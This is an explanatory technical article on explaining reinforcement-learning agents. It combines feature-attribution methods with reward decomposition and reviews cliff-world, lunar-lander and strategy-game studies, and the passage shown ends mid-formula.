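# Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent's decisions by input and by reward: feature attribution combined with reward decomposition

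## Rewards, value estimates and feature attribution

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number as its reward, and it learns to maximize its total reward. That number often combines several objectives. The designer of a self-driving vehicle may award points for progress towards the destination, deduct points for coming close to an obstacle, and train the vehicle on the sum. If the trained vehicle brakes on an open road, an engineer will want to know which observation mattered for the decision, and for which objective. For example, the distance reading may have mattered because of a possible collision or a possible delay.

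Researchers have mostly studied feature attribution and reward decomposition separately. Feature attribution, which they developed largely for models that make single predictions, such as image classifiers, gives each observed variable a share of a model's output. Reward decomposition keeps the agent's objectives separate and shows how much reward the agent expects an action to earn on each. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, put the two in different branches of their classification and remarked that reward-based explanations need further steps before anyone can act on them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six groups of researchers who have since combined decomposition with other techniques. Attribution combines naturally with decomposition because a short piece of algebra connects the two.

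### States, policies and Q-values

The state $s$ is a list of numbers that describes the agent's situation at one step. Each number is an input feature, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the fuel left in the tank. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability that it chooses each action $a$ in each state. An action can lead to rewards at later steps, so the agent has to count future rewards as well as the immediate one. It usually discounts them, multiplying each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that comes two steps later is worth 8.1 now.

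The Q-value is the discounted future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\right],$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over everything that chance and the policy may bring. In most modern systems a neural network estimates these values from the features, and a greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimate. For such an agent, whatever moved the Q-values moved the choice.

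Now let the reward be a weighted sum of named reward components, $R=\sum_c w_c R_c$, with $w_c$ the reward weight of component $c$. If one puts this sum into the formula above, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages and the constant weights come out in front:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_c w_c\,Q_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Each $Q_c^{\pi}$ is a component Q-value, the discounted future amount of one reward component. Milani and colleagues give the same equation without weights. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), the agent receives a vector of rewards at each step, with one entry per type, and learns to maximise their total. A viewer sees each action's component Q-values as bars. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that an ordinary Q-value mixes the positive and negative factors behind a decision,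 while the component values show them separately.

The equation holds only if every $Q_c$ refers to the same policy. Suppose a vehicle drives on to a fork, where either turn ends the trip. Turning left earns 1 for safety and 0 for progress, and turning right earns the reverse. If the safety value assumes a left turn and the progress value assumes a right turn, each is 1 and they add up to 2, though neither route earns more than 1 in total. An agent makes this error if it learns each component as if that component alone governed its future behaviour. Algorithms that avoid the error are a separate topic.

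### Three families of attribution

An attribution method takes a function $f$ and an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ and returns a number $\phi_i$ for each feature. For an agent, $f$ can be the Q-value of one fixed action as a function of the state. All three families compare the input with a baseline $x'$, which represents the features' absence or their ordinary values.

Perturbation methods change a feature and subtract the outputs:

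$$\phi_i=f(x)-f(x_1,\dots,x'_i,\dots,x_n).$$

In image-based tasks, the change is often a blur. Milani and colleagues describe a technique by Greydanus and others that blurs a patch of the agent's screen and measures how much the policy changes. The calculation is easy to explain and needs only one extra evaluation per feature, but it can mislead when features interact. Take $f=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero. Removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each receives a contribution of 1, and the contributions add up to twice the total change in output. With $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$, removing one feature changes nothing while the other remains, so each receives zero. Two sensors that detect the same obstacle could produce this result, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the obstacle.

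Shapley values deal with interactions by considering every order in which the features could arrive. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

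$N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The term in brackets is the amount feature $i$ adds when it joins $S$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. For the product $x_1x_2$, the feature added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so each contributes one half on average. The contributions now add up to the change in output, a property called efficiency, completeness or local accuracy.

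A neural network needs a value for every input feature, so computing $v(S)$ requires a way to fill in the features outside $S$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) distinguish three common choices in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. One can fill in the missing features from a fixed baseline input, average over values from a set of observed inputs while ignoring what the known features imply (marginal Shapley values), or average only over values that are plausible given the known features (conditional Shapley values). The choice affects what a zero attribution means. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a function that returns $x_1$ and never uses $x_2$. Marginal Shapley values give $x_2$ no credit, but conditional ones give it some whenever the two features are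 correlated, because $x_2$ then carries information about $x_1$. This matters particularly for reward components, since each typically depends on only some of the features. Researchers also disagree about what Shapley values mean when the model is an agent rather than a classifier.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. The exact formula needs $v$ for all $2^n$ subsets of features. Four features give only 16 subsets, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features, beyond which the values have to be approximated. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defined SHAP values (for "Shapley additive explanations") as the Shapley values of the model's expected output given the known features. They add up to the difference between the actual output and a base value, which is the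 output one would predict without knowing any features. Kernel SHAP, the paper's estimator for arbitrary models, samples subsets of features and estimates the contributions with a weighted linear regression. DeepSHAP is much faster but works only on neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the layers. According to Chen and colleagues, DeepSHAP has no sampling variance, so it returns the same numbers every time, but it is biased, so those numbers can be consistently too high or too low. Kernel SHAP has little or no bias, but its results vary from run to run.

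Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replace the switching on and off of features by a gradual passage from baseline to input:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The gradient at the input alone can miss a variable's contribution, because a function can flatten out. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no contribution to the variable, even though it wholly determines the output. Integrating the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ includes the rise, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus the contributions then sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. In practice, a sum over points on the line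 approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough to come within 5 per cent, and they advise checking that the contributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$ and using more points if they don't.

Even methods that share this additive property can split the total differently. For $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients credit the whole change to $x_1$ because it is the smaller variable all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values give each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two methods somewhat subjective, which seems right. Explanations can also differ widely on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

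### The choice of baseline

The baseline can matter as much as the method. Sarpong and Commey return to the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients give one half to each feature with the baseline $(0,0)$, but give everything to $x_2$ with the baseline $(1,0)$, because $x_1$ is then the same in the baseline and the input. The function and its output are the same in both cases, and neither attribution is wrong, because each compares the input with a different baseline.

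Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser. A vehicle's state has no obvious equivalent. The all-zeros input that many programs use by default would represent a car that has hit an obstacle and run out of fuel, because its obstacle distance and fuel level would both be zero. Chen and colleagues show that zero can be an arbitrary choice, using a model that takes a person's sex as an input. Recoding that variable from 0 to 1 changes its attribution from 0 to −10, though the model and the person stay the same. They prefer to average over many baselines drawn from data. For an agent, these could be states from its own past runs, and the base value is then the average Q-value over those states. However, the marginal version can combine features into states that never occur, where training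 did not constrain the network's output.

Choosing a baseline is harder for a decomposed agent, because an input that is neutral for safety may not be neutral for progress. The connection between feature attribution and reward decomposition depends on using the same baseline for every component, even when separate baselines would suit the components better.

### Attributing each component separately

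Write $A_i(f)$ for the attribution of feature $i$ when the function is $f$ and the input and baseline are fixed. Shapley values and integrated gradients are both linear in the function: for any functions $f$ and $g$ and any constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$A_i(\alpha f+\beta g)=\alpha A_i(f)+\beta A_i(g).$$

Sundararajan and colleagues state this property as an axiom that a good attribution method should satisfy, and Beechey and colleagues list it among the axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value. It also follows from the formulas. For Shapley values, filling in missing features and averaging can be done separately for each term in a sum of functions, so $v(S)$ for the sum is the sum of the separate $v(S)$, and each bracketed difference splits in the same way. For integrated gradients, the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and the same holds for integrals. Signed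 subtraction, the simplest kind of perturbation, is also linear.

Applied to the decomposed Q-value, the property gives

$$A_i(Q)=A_i\Bigl(\sum_c w_c Q_c\Bigr)=\sum_c w_c\,A_i(Q_c).$$

A feature's attribution for the total Q-value is the weighted sum of its attributions for the component Q-values, and the base values combine in the same way. For a given action, one can arrange the attributions $A_i(Q_c)$ in a table with a row for each reward component and a column for each input feature. The cells in a row, plus the base value, add up to that component's Q-value. Each feature's ordinary attribution is the weighted sum of the cells in its column. One can therefore recover the ordinary explanation from the table, but not the table from the ordinary explanation, because many different tables have the same weighted column totals.

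Suppose the vehicle has two features, obstacle distance and fuel, and two reward components with a weight of 1 each. For one action in one state the table might look like this:

| Reward component | Base value | Obstacle distance | Fuel | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2 | +3 | 0 | 5 |
| Progress | 5 | −2.5 | +0.5 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 8 |

Ordinary attribution yields only the bottom row, where each feature contributes a modest +0.5 and neither dominates the decision. Reward decomposition alone yields only the last column, 5 for safety and 3 for progress, without showing how each feature affects those values. The individual cells show that obstacle distance raises the safety value by 3 and lowers the progress value by 2.5, perhaps because the clear road is also the longer one. Its small total therefore hides a conflict between the two objectives. Fuel involves no such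 conflict, since it has no effect on safety and a small positive effect on progress.

If the engineer doubles the weight on progress, the contribution of obstacle distance becomes $3-5=-2$ and that of fuel becomes $+1$, so two features that looked alike now have opposite signs. But these figures describe the old policy under the new weights. An agent retrained with those weights may behave differently, which would also change its component Q-values.

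A greedy agent chooses by comparing actions, but a table for one action explains only that action's value. Because attribution is linear, the table for the difference $Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)$ is the table for $a$ minus the table for $b$, cell by cell. Summing each row of the result, including the base value, gives the difference between the two actions' component Q-values, which the literature calls a reward difference explanation (RDX). If $a$ already has a higher value than $b$ at the baseline, part of the preference is not attributable to any feature, and a chart that omits the base values will not account for the choice.

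### Where the sums stop agreeing

The identity is exact in theory, but ordinary programming decisions can break it. The clearest case is using different baselines for different components. Suppose two components both equal $x_1x_2$, with unit weights, and the input is $(1,1)$. The total's attribution is $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ and $(0,2)$ with the baseline $(1,0)$. If an analyst uses one baseline for the first component and the other baseline for the second, the component attributions add up to $(0.5,1.5)$, which doesn't match the total's attribution under either baseline.

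An estimate from randomly drawn orderings of the features is a weighted sum of model outputs. If every component uses the same orderings and baseline states, a feature's estimated contributions to the components therefore add up exactly to its estimated contribution to the total, even though each estimate is noisy. If each component uses fresh random draws, the sums no longer match, and only more samples bring them back into agreement. When the total Q-value is a final weighted sum of the component outputs, DeepSHAP passes the contributions through that last step in proportion to the weights. If a separate network is trained for the total, its values may differ from the sum of the components, and Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can return different attributions even for two networks that compute the same function.

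Normalisation is common because components often have different scales, and a chart looks better when every row fills it. However, it also changes the column sums. Dividing each row of the vehicle's table by its largest absolute value turns the safety row into 1 and 0 and the progress row into −1 and +0.2. The obstacle distance column now sums to 0 and the fuel column to 0.2, although the two features contributed equally to the original total.

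Taking absolute values also stops the component attributions from adding up to the total. Absolute values are common in saliency maps, which colour an image by how strongly each region affects the output, and in summaries over many decisions, where positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. In the table, the absolute component contributions of obstacle distance are 3 and 2.5, which sum to 5.5, but its absolute contribution to the total is only 0.5. Bars of average absolute attribution for each component will therefore generally add up to more than the bar for the whole Q-value. Sarpong and Commey note a related problem in SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, but averaging absolute values gives a result that is not the gradient of any smoothed model. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations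 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) observes that the size and sign of an attribution get their meaning from completeness. Without the signs, the table also no longer shows the opposition between safety and progress.

An analyst can test for all of these faults by adding up the rows and columns, but this test cannot check whether the component Q-values are correct. If the learned safety value describes a policy that the vehicle does not follow, the table will divide a wrong number among the features even though its sums are consistent.

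## Cliff world: learning a correct value for each reward

An agent can choose good actions even when its component Q-values are wrong, because a greedy policy depends only on which action has the highest total. But an explanation by reward shows the component values themselves. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues compared three algorithms for learning these values. They found that one, which had done well on a video game, produces values that don't match the future rewards the agent can expect.

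### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers first developed these algorithms for other purposes. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. An arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. The agent reaches a globally optimal policy if every subagent uses Sarsa, which learns from the actions that the whole agent takes. Its behaviour is suboptimal if every subagent uses Q-learning, which calculates values as if the subagent's own best action came next.

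Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, accepted this loss in exchange for faster learning; they were not trying to explain the agent's decisions. Their hybrid reward architecture (HRA) is a network with a separate output, or head, for each reward component, and Q-learning trains every head. The value of one fruit on a grid depends almost entirely on where the agent is and whether the fruit is still there, so it is easier to learn than the value of the whole game. HRA beat an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) with the same network at collecting fruit on a 10-by-10 grid, and it scored above human level at Ms. Pac-Man. They acknowledged that acting on HRA's summed values generally does not give an optimal policy.

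A year later, Erwig, Fern and colleagues aimed to explain decisions in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. They worked with programs that leave some decisions to reinforcement learning, and had the programmer label each reward with a type. They learned a value for each type using Russell and Zimdars's Sarsa-based rule. The 2019 paper, which shares three authors with theirs, argued that neither this rule nor HRA's is satisfactory for explanation.

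### Three assumptions about the next action

All three algorithms in the comparison share one update. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives an amount $r_c$ of each reward component and arrives in state $s'$. The algorithm then moves each $Q_c(s,a)$ a small step towards the target

$$r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a').$$

The first term is a reward that the agent has just received. The second is an estimate of everything that follows, and it depends on which action $a'$ one assumes the agent will take next:

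$$a'=\begin{cases}\arg\max_{a}Q_c(s',a) & \text{HRA: the best action for component } c\\[2pt] a_{t+1} & \text{drSARSA: the action taken while exploring}\\[2pt] \arg\max_{a}\sum_{k}Q_k(s',a) & \text{drQ: the best action for the total}\end{cases}$$

The "dr" stands for decomposed reward. A small example, adapted from Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much the assumption matters. An agent can wait where it is, go to a first goal that earns 1 point of one reward component, or go to a second goal that earns 0.8 points of another. Reaching either goal ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is to go straight to the first goal, for a value of 1. The three rules assign these values to waiting for one step, if the drSARSA agent picks one of its three actions at random 10 per cent of the time:

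| Rule | First component | Second component | Total for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.62 |
| drSARSA | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| drQ | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

As with the vehicle at the fork, HRA's total of 1.62 includes both goals, although the agent can reach only one. Waiting therefore looks better than the 1 point for going to the first goal. It still looks better at the next step, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing.

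Laroche and colleagues trace the error to the order of two operations. HRA takes the maximum for each component and then adds, whereas the true value requires adding first and then taking the maximum. For non-negative weights,

$$\sum_c w_c\max_{a'}Q_c(s',a')\;\ge\;\max_{a'}\sum_c w_c\,Q_c(s',a'),$$

so HRA overestimates the total wherever the components favour different actions. In a maze game with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts, an agent trained this way with a discount factor of 0.9 went to the centre and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a discount factor of 0.4 the same method was near-optimal, because distant fruit then counted for little and the agent simply went to the nearest one. Each component still assumed its own best future, so good play was no evidence that the component values were right.

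Van Seijen and colleagues provide an even clearer example. They got their best results on the fruit grid with a variant that evaluates every component under a policy of uniformly random moves. Because all the components refer to the same policy, they add up to a Q-value, but it is the Q-value of an agent that moves at random, while the actual agent goes purposefully from fruit to fruit.

drSARSA avoids HRA's error because every component learns from the same next action. But during training the agent sometimes acts at random in order to discover what its other actions lead to, and the values include the consequences of these random moves. In the example, the second component is worth 0.02 because the exploring agent occasionally stumbles into the second goal. The trained agent usually runs without exploration and never goes there. Near a cliff the same effect would add an expected penalty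 for falls that the trained agent doesn't risk, and in a strategy game it later inflated an agent's estimates of harm to friendly units. Reducing exploration during training does not solve the problem, as Juozapaitis and colleagues point out, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions that the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn them.

### Why drQ converges to the right components

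drQ is an off-policy algorithm, which means that the agent can explore while it learns the values of a different policy. Here that policy is the greedy one for the total reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025), which divides expected outcomes by time step, also learns off-policy so that it can compare optimal actions with non-optimal ones.

The total is the easier half of the argument. Let $a^+$ be the action with the highest total value in $s'$. Adding drQ's targets over all components gives

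$$\sum_c\bigl[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+)\bigr]=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

which is the target of ordinary Q-learning on the undivided reward. The standard proofs for Q-learning therefore show that the total converges to the optimal Q-value. Laroche and colleagues had used the same reasoning for a rule that they called empathic planning, as opposed to the "egocentric" planning of HRA.

The proof for the components needs a further step. Proofs of this kind normally rely on each update being a contraction, a mapping that brings any two sets of estimates closer together. drQ's component updates are not contractions early in training, because a small change in the total can switch the greedy action and abruptly shift a component's target. Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that the updates become contractions after a finite number of steps. Intuitively, once the totals are accurate enough, the greedy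 action in each state stops changing, and every component is then learning the value of one fixed policy.

The theorem covers the case in which the algorithm stores a separate number for every state, action and component in a table. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, then with probability 1 every learned $Q_c(s,a)$ converges to $Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a)$, the component value under the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The workshop paper outlines this argument and leaves the full proof to a longer version. It also refers to a single optimal policy, although there can be more than one. If both goals in the example were worth 1 point, going to either would be optimal, and the two optimal policies would have the same total value but different component values.

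drQ gives up one of HRA's advantages. HRA can hide from each head the features that don't affect its own reward. A drQ component has to anticipate what the whole agent will do next, and Laroche and colleagues lose their convergence guarantee as soon as a component sees only part of the state. This also affects how one should read an attribution table. The amount of fuel left may have no direct effect on a vehicle's safety reward, yet it can influence the safety value if the vehicle takes a different road when fuel is low.

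For problems with too many states for a table, Juozapaitis and colleagues combine drQ with DQN and call the result drDQN. The agent stores its experiences in a memory and trains on random samples from it. For each sample, the network's output $Q_c(s,a;\theta_c)$ moves towards

$$y_c=r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+;\theta'_c),\qquad a^+=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_c Q_c(s',a';\theta'_c),$$

where $\theta'_c$ are the parameters of an older copy of the network, which training refreshes from time to time. If $s'$ ends the episode, the target is just $r_c$. According to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), a method from 2020 called RD² picks its next action by the same rule. The theorem does not extend to these networks, so whether their component values are accurate is a matter for experiment.

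### The cliff-world experiment

Cliff world is a grid whose cells can contain cliffs, a monster, gold bars or treasure. It is small enough for the researchers to compute the exact component Q-values and compare them with the learned ones. The four reward components are cliffs (−10), gold bars (+10), treasure (+1 for one and +15 for the other) and the monster. The monster's reward is −20 in the paper's text but −2 in the caption under the map. An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The agent can move in four directions, and moving into the edge of the grid has no effect. The optimal route goes around and along a range of cliffs to the 15-point treasure and avoids the monster.

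Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent with the deep version of each algorithm, using a discount factor of 0.99 and exploration that fell from 90 to 10 per cent of moves. At intervals they calculated the exact component values of the agent's greedy policy from the known rules of the grid, and measured the average absolute difference between these and the learned values. Over five runs, drDQN and the deep version of drSARSA learned the optimal policy, and the difference fell to nearly zero for both. HRA did not learn the task, and its difference stayed large.

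In the cell directly below the treasure, for example, the correct move is up, but the HRA agent kept moving right into the wall until the episode ran out of time. All four actions had similar treasure values, but the three that did not end the episode also had a substantial gold value. The gold values were learned as if the agent would leave after bumping into the wall and fetch the gold among the cliffs, while the treasure values were learned as if it would go up and take the treasure.

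This can easily happen. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one step reduces the value of a 15-point treasure by only 0.15. Any gold value above 0.15 therefore makes waiting look better, and a 10-point gold bar is worth more than that even from 400 steps away. The greedy agent collects neither reward, so its explanation wrongly predicts both.

The cliff world results are convincing evidence against HRA as a basis for explanations, but they don't help much in choosing between drQ and drSARSA. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that their experiments show drSARSA's explanations can violate intuition, but drSARSA's values in cliff world were close to exact, and they describe no such explanation in either of their case studies. The argument for drQ over drSARSA rests on the theory. The networks in cliff world were linear, with one input for each position, which makes them equivalent to a table,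 so the experiment tests the setting that the theorem already covers.

### Comparing two actions

Even correct component values can be hard to read when there are many of them. Erwig and colleagues introduced two summaries for the question of why an agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, and Juozapaitis and colleagues extended the second. In symbols, the reward difference explanation (RDX) is

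$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2).$$

Positive entries are advantages of $a_1$ and negative entries are disadvantages. If the reward weights are not all 1, the differences can be compared only after each is multiplied by its weight.

The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) picks out the entries that settle the matter. First add up the sizes of all the disadvantages:

$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|.$$

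The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of components whose advantages together exceed this amount:

$$\mathrm{MSX}^+=\arg\min_{M}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d.$$

One can find it by adding advantages from the largest down until their sum passes $d$. The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why none of these advantages is superfluous. It uses the just-insufficient advantage $v$, which is what remains of MSX⁺ after removing its smallest member:

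$$v=\sum_{c\in\mathrm{MSX}^+}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in\mathrm{MSX}^+}\Delta_c,$$

$$\mathrm{MSX}^-=\arg\min_{M}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}(-\Delta_c)>v.$$

Suppose the four differences are +4, +3, +1 and −5. The total disadvantage $d$ is 5. The advantage of 4 is not enough to outweigh it, but 4 and 3 add up to 7, so MSX⁺ is {4, 3} and the advantage of 1 is left out. Without the 3, only 4 would remain, so $v=4$. The disadvantage of 5 exceeds that, so MSX⁻ is {5}. The explanation is that the first two advantages together outweigh everything against the action, and both are necessary because of the one large disadvantage. If an action has no disadvantages, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty.

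Erwig and colleagues tested the positive part on a grid with nine reward types, eight for fruits and one for random lightning. In one state, three fruits gave moving right an advantage of 0.22 over moving up, against disadvantages of 0.20. Compared with moving left, a single fruit's advantage of 0.14 outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. Across all pairs of actions under an optimal policy, one reward type was enough in the vast majority of cases. The sets are short, but the margins can be narrow. An error of 0.02 in one component would invalidate the first explanation. Later researchers have applied the same idea to pairs of inputs and rewards and to objectives that combine non-linearly.

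### Lunar lander

The second case study uses lunar lander, a standard test problem in which the agent steers a small spacecraft to a landing pad. Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation of the current version, lists eight input features: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, angular velocity, and whether each of the two legs touches the ground. The agent has four actions: do nothing, fire the main engine, or fire the left or right engine to turn the craft. Fuel is unlimited, and an episode counts as solved at 200 points.

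Most of the reward is shaping, meaning intermediate reward that guides the agent before it has ever landed. The simulator's source file, *lunar_lander.py*, computes a score for each state,

$$\Phi=-100\sqrt{x^2+y^2}-100\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}-100\,|\theta|+10\,l_1+10\,l_2,$$

where $x$ and $y$ give the position relative to the pad, $v_x$ and $v_y$ the velocity, $\theta$ the angle, and $l_1$ and $l_2$ are 1 for a leg on the ground and 0 otherwise. At each step the agent receives the change in $\Phi$ since the previous step, minus 0.3 points if it fires the main engine or 0.03 if it fires a side engine. The episode ends with −100 if the craft crashes or leaves the screen sideways, and with +100 if it comes to rest. In the code, this final amount replaces the other rewards of the last step, so a decomposition that still counted shaping or fuel there would not add up to the agent's reward. Farama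 Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version for research on multiple objectives, returns four separate rewards: one for landing or crashing, one for shaping, and one for each kind of fuel cost.

Juozapaitis and colleagues used eight reward components. They separated the crash penalty from the landing bonus, kept the two fuel penalties, and split the shaping reward into angle, leg contact, distance to the pad and velocity. Their networks had one hidden layer of 64 units. The drDQN and drDSARSA agents learned to land safely and consistently. The HRA agent got worse as training went on and often did nothing when it should have fired an engine. Its RDX before one crash showed that doing nothing scored better on fuel, velocity and stability.

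The results for the successful agents were also surprising. Near the landing pad, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted of the shaping rewards for velocity and distance. Landing and crashing played little part in it, although one might expect the danger of a crash to matter most there. The same was true of most other decisions. Juozapaitis and colleagues concluded that the shaping rewards almost entirely govern these policies.

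That conclusion goes somewhat further than an RDX can support. Each step lasts a fiftieth of a second, and a competent agent can usually correct one poor action at the next step. Both actions then lead to a safe landing, so the crash and landing components cancel out of the difference, however important they were in training. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) found a pattern that fits this explanation in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents on a version of lunar lander with continuous engine power and measured how much each component affected the direction in which training would adjust the action. Over ten runs, the crash penalty's influence was large early on and then declined, while the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity remained influential. They also suspect that agents rely too much on shaping,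 though component values alone cannot show how a retrained agent would behave.

The decomposition also exposed faults in the learning process. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that the HRA agent had very large positive values for components that, by their account, could only be negative, such as the velocity penalty. They traced these to the Adam optimiser, whose adaptive step sizes can produce small positive values early in training, which then feed into later update targets and grow. In the standard source file, however, a lander that slows down earns positive velocity reward, so only the size of the velocity values would be suspicious, unless the researchers' modified simulator penalised speed itself. The crash penalty is a clearer test because it can never be positive. In MacGlashan and colleagues' agents, its estimated value hovered around zero and sometimes rose above it once the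 agent had learned to land. Constraining its sign removed the error without changing the agent's performance.

MacGlashan and colleagues found another fault by comparing each component's predictions with the reward the agent later received. Most matched well, but the landing prediction stopped changing after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before giving the landing bonus, and the eight input features stay constant during that time. The input therefore lacked the information needed to predict how soon the bonus would come, and no update rule could have fixed that. Adding a feature that counted the time since the craft stopped moving improved the predictions markedly.

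The same comparison is worth making before applying feature attribution to a component. For the chosen action, an analyst can run the greedy policy from the state being explained and add up the discounted reward of each type. For a rejected action, the agent takes that action once and then follows the greedy policy. HRA would fail this test in the cell below the cliff-world treasure. Attribution could still divide HRA's gold value among the inputs, but the shares would explain a trip to the gold that the agent never makes, because it keeps pushing against the wall.

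## A strategy game: one saliency map for each reward

An accurate component Q-value shows how much reward of one type the agent expects, but not which part of the situation produced that value. In 2018 researchers at Oregon State University built a game-playing agent that displayed both. Each possible action had a bar for every reward component, and each bar had saliency maps marking the objects that affected its value. The researchers tested whether these displays helped people with no training in AI to understand the agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports the results, and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) adds further analyses of the same experiment.

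### The game and the agent

The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map, surrounded by four quadrants with forts, towns, cities and other tanks, some friendly and some hostile. At each decision point the agent has to attack one quadrant. It gains points when enemies suffer damage and loses points when it or its friends do. Big forts have more health than small ones and do more damage, so attacking one may earn more points but shorten the tank's life. When the agent destroys something, a new map appears and the tank keeps its remaining health. The game ends when the tank is destroyed.

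The researchers wrote their own game because popular strategy games offer so many actions that spectators notice different events. Their game offers only four actions, so every participant could judge the same decisions.

The reward has six components: damage and destruction, each counted separately for enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns and cities. For each component, a separate neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units estimates the value of each of the four actions. The input is a stack of seven 40-by-40 images. Five show where each kind of unit is, one shows health, and one distinguishes friends from enemies. The agent adds up the six outputs for each action and picks the action with the highest total. It learned from 30,000 games with the drSARSA rule, while its share of random moves fell from 90 to 10 per cent.

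### Changing one object at a time

Anderson and colleagues adapted a perturbation method from image classification. Instead of blurring patches of pixels, they changed one property of one object and measured the effect on each component Q-value. There were five kinds of change, and each produced its own map:

| Saliency map | Change to the object |
|---|---|
| Health | Raise or lower its health by 30 per cent |
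| Tank | Remove the tank |
| Friend or enemy | Switch it to the other side |
| Size | Turn big into small, or small into big |
| City or fort | Turn a city into a fort, or a fort into a city |

These changes are easier to interpret than a blur. If making a fort friendly greatly changes the value for enemy damage, the network is evidently using the fort's allegiance to predict that reward. But some of the altered inputs may never occur in play. The researchers removed a tank by erasing it from the tank image only. The health image would then still show the health of an object with no type, which the network would not have learned to value in training.

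For component $c$, action $a$ and a change of type $t$ to object $u$, the brightness on the map is

$$b_u=\frac{\left|Q_c(s'_u,a)-Q_c(s,a)\right|}{M_{c,t}},$$

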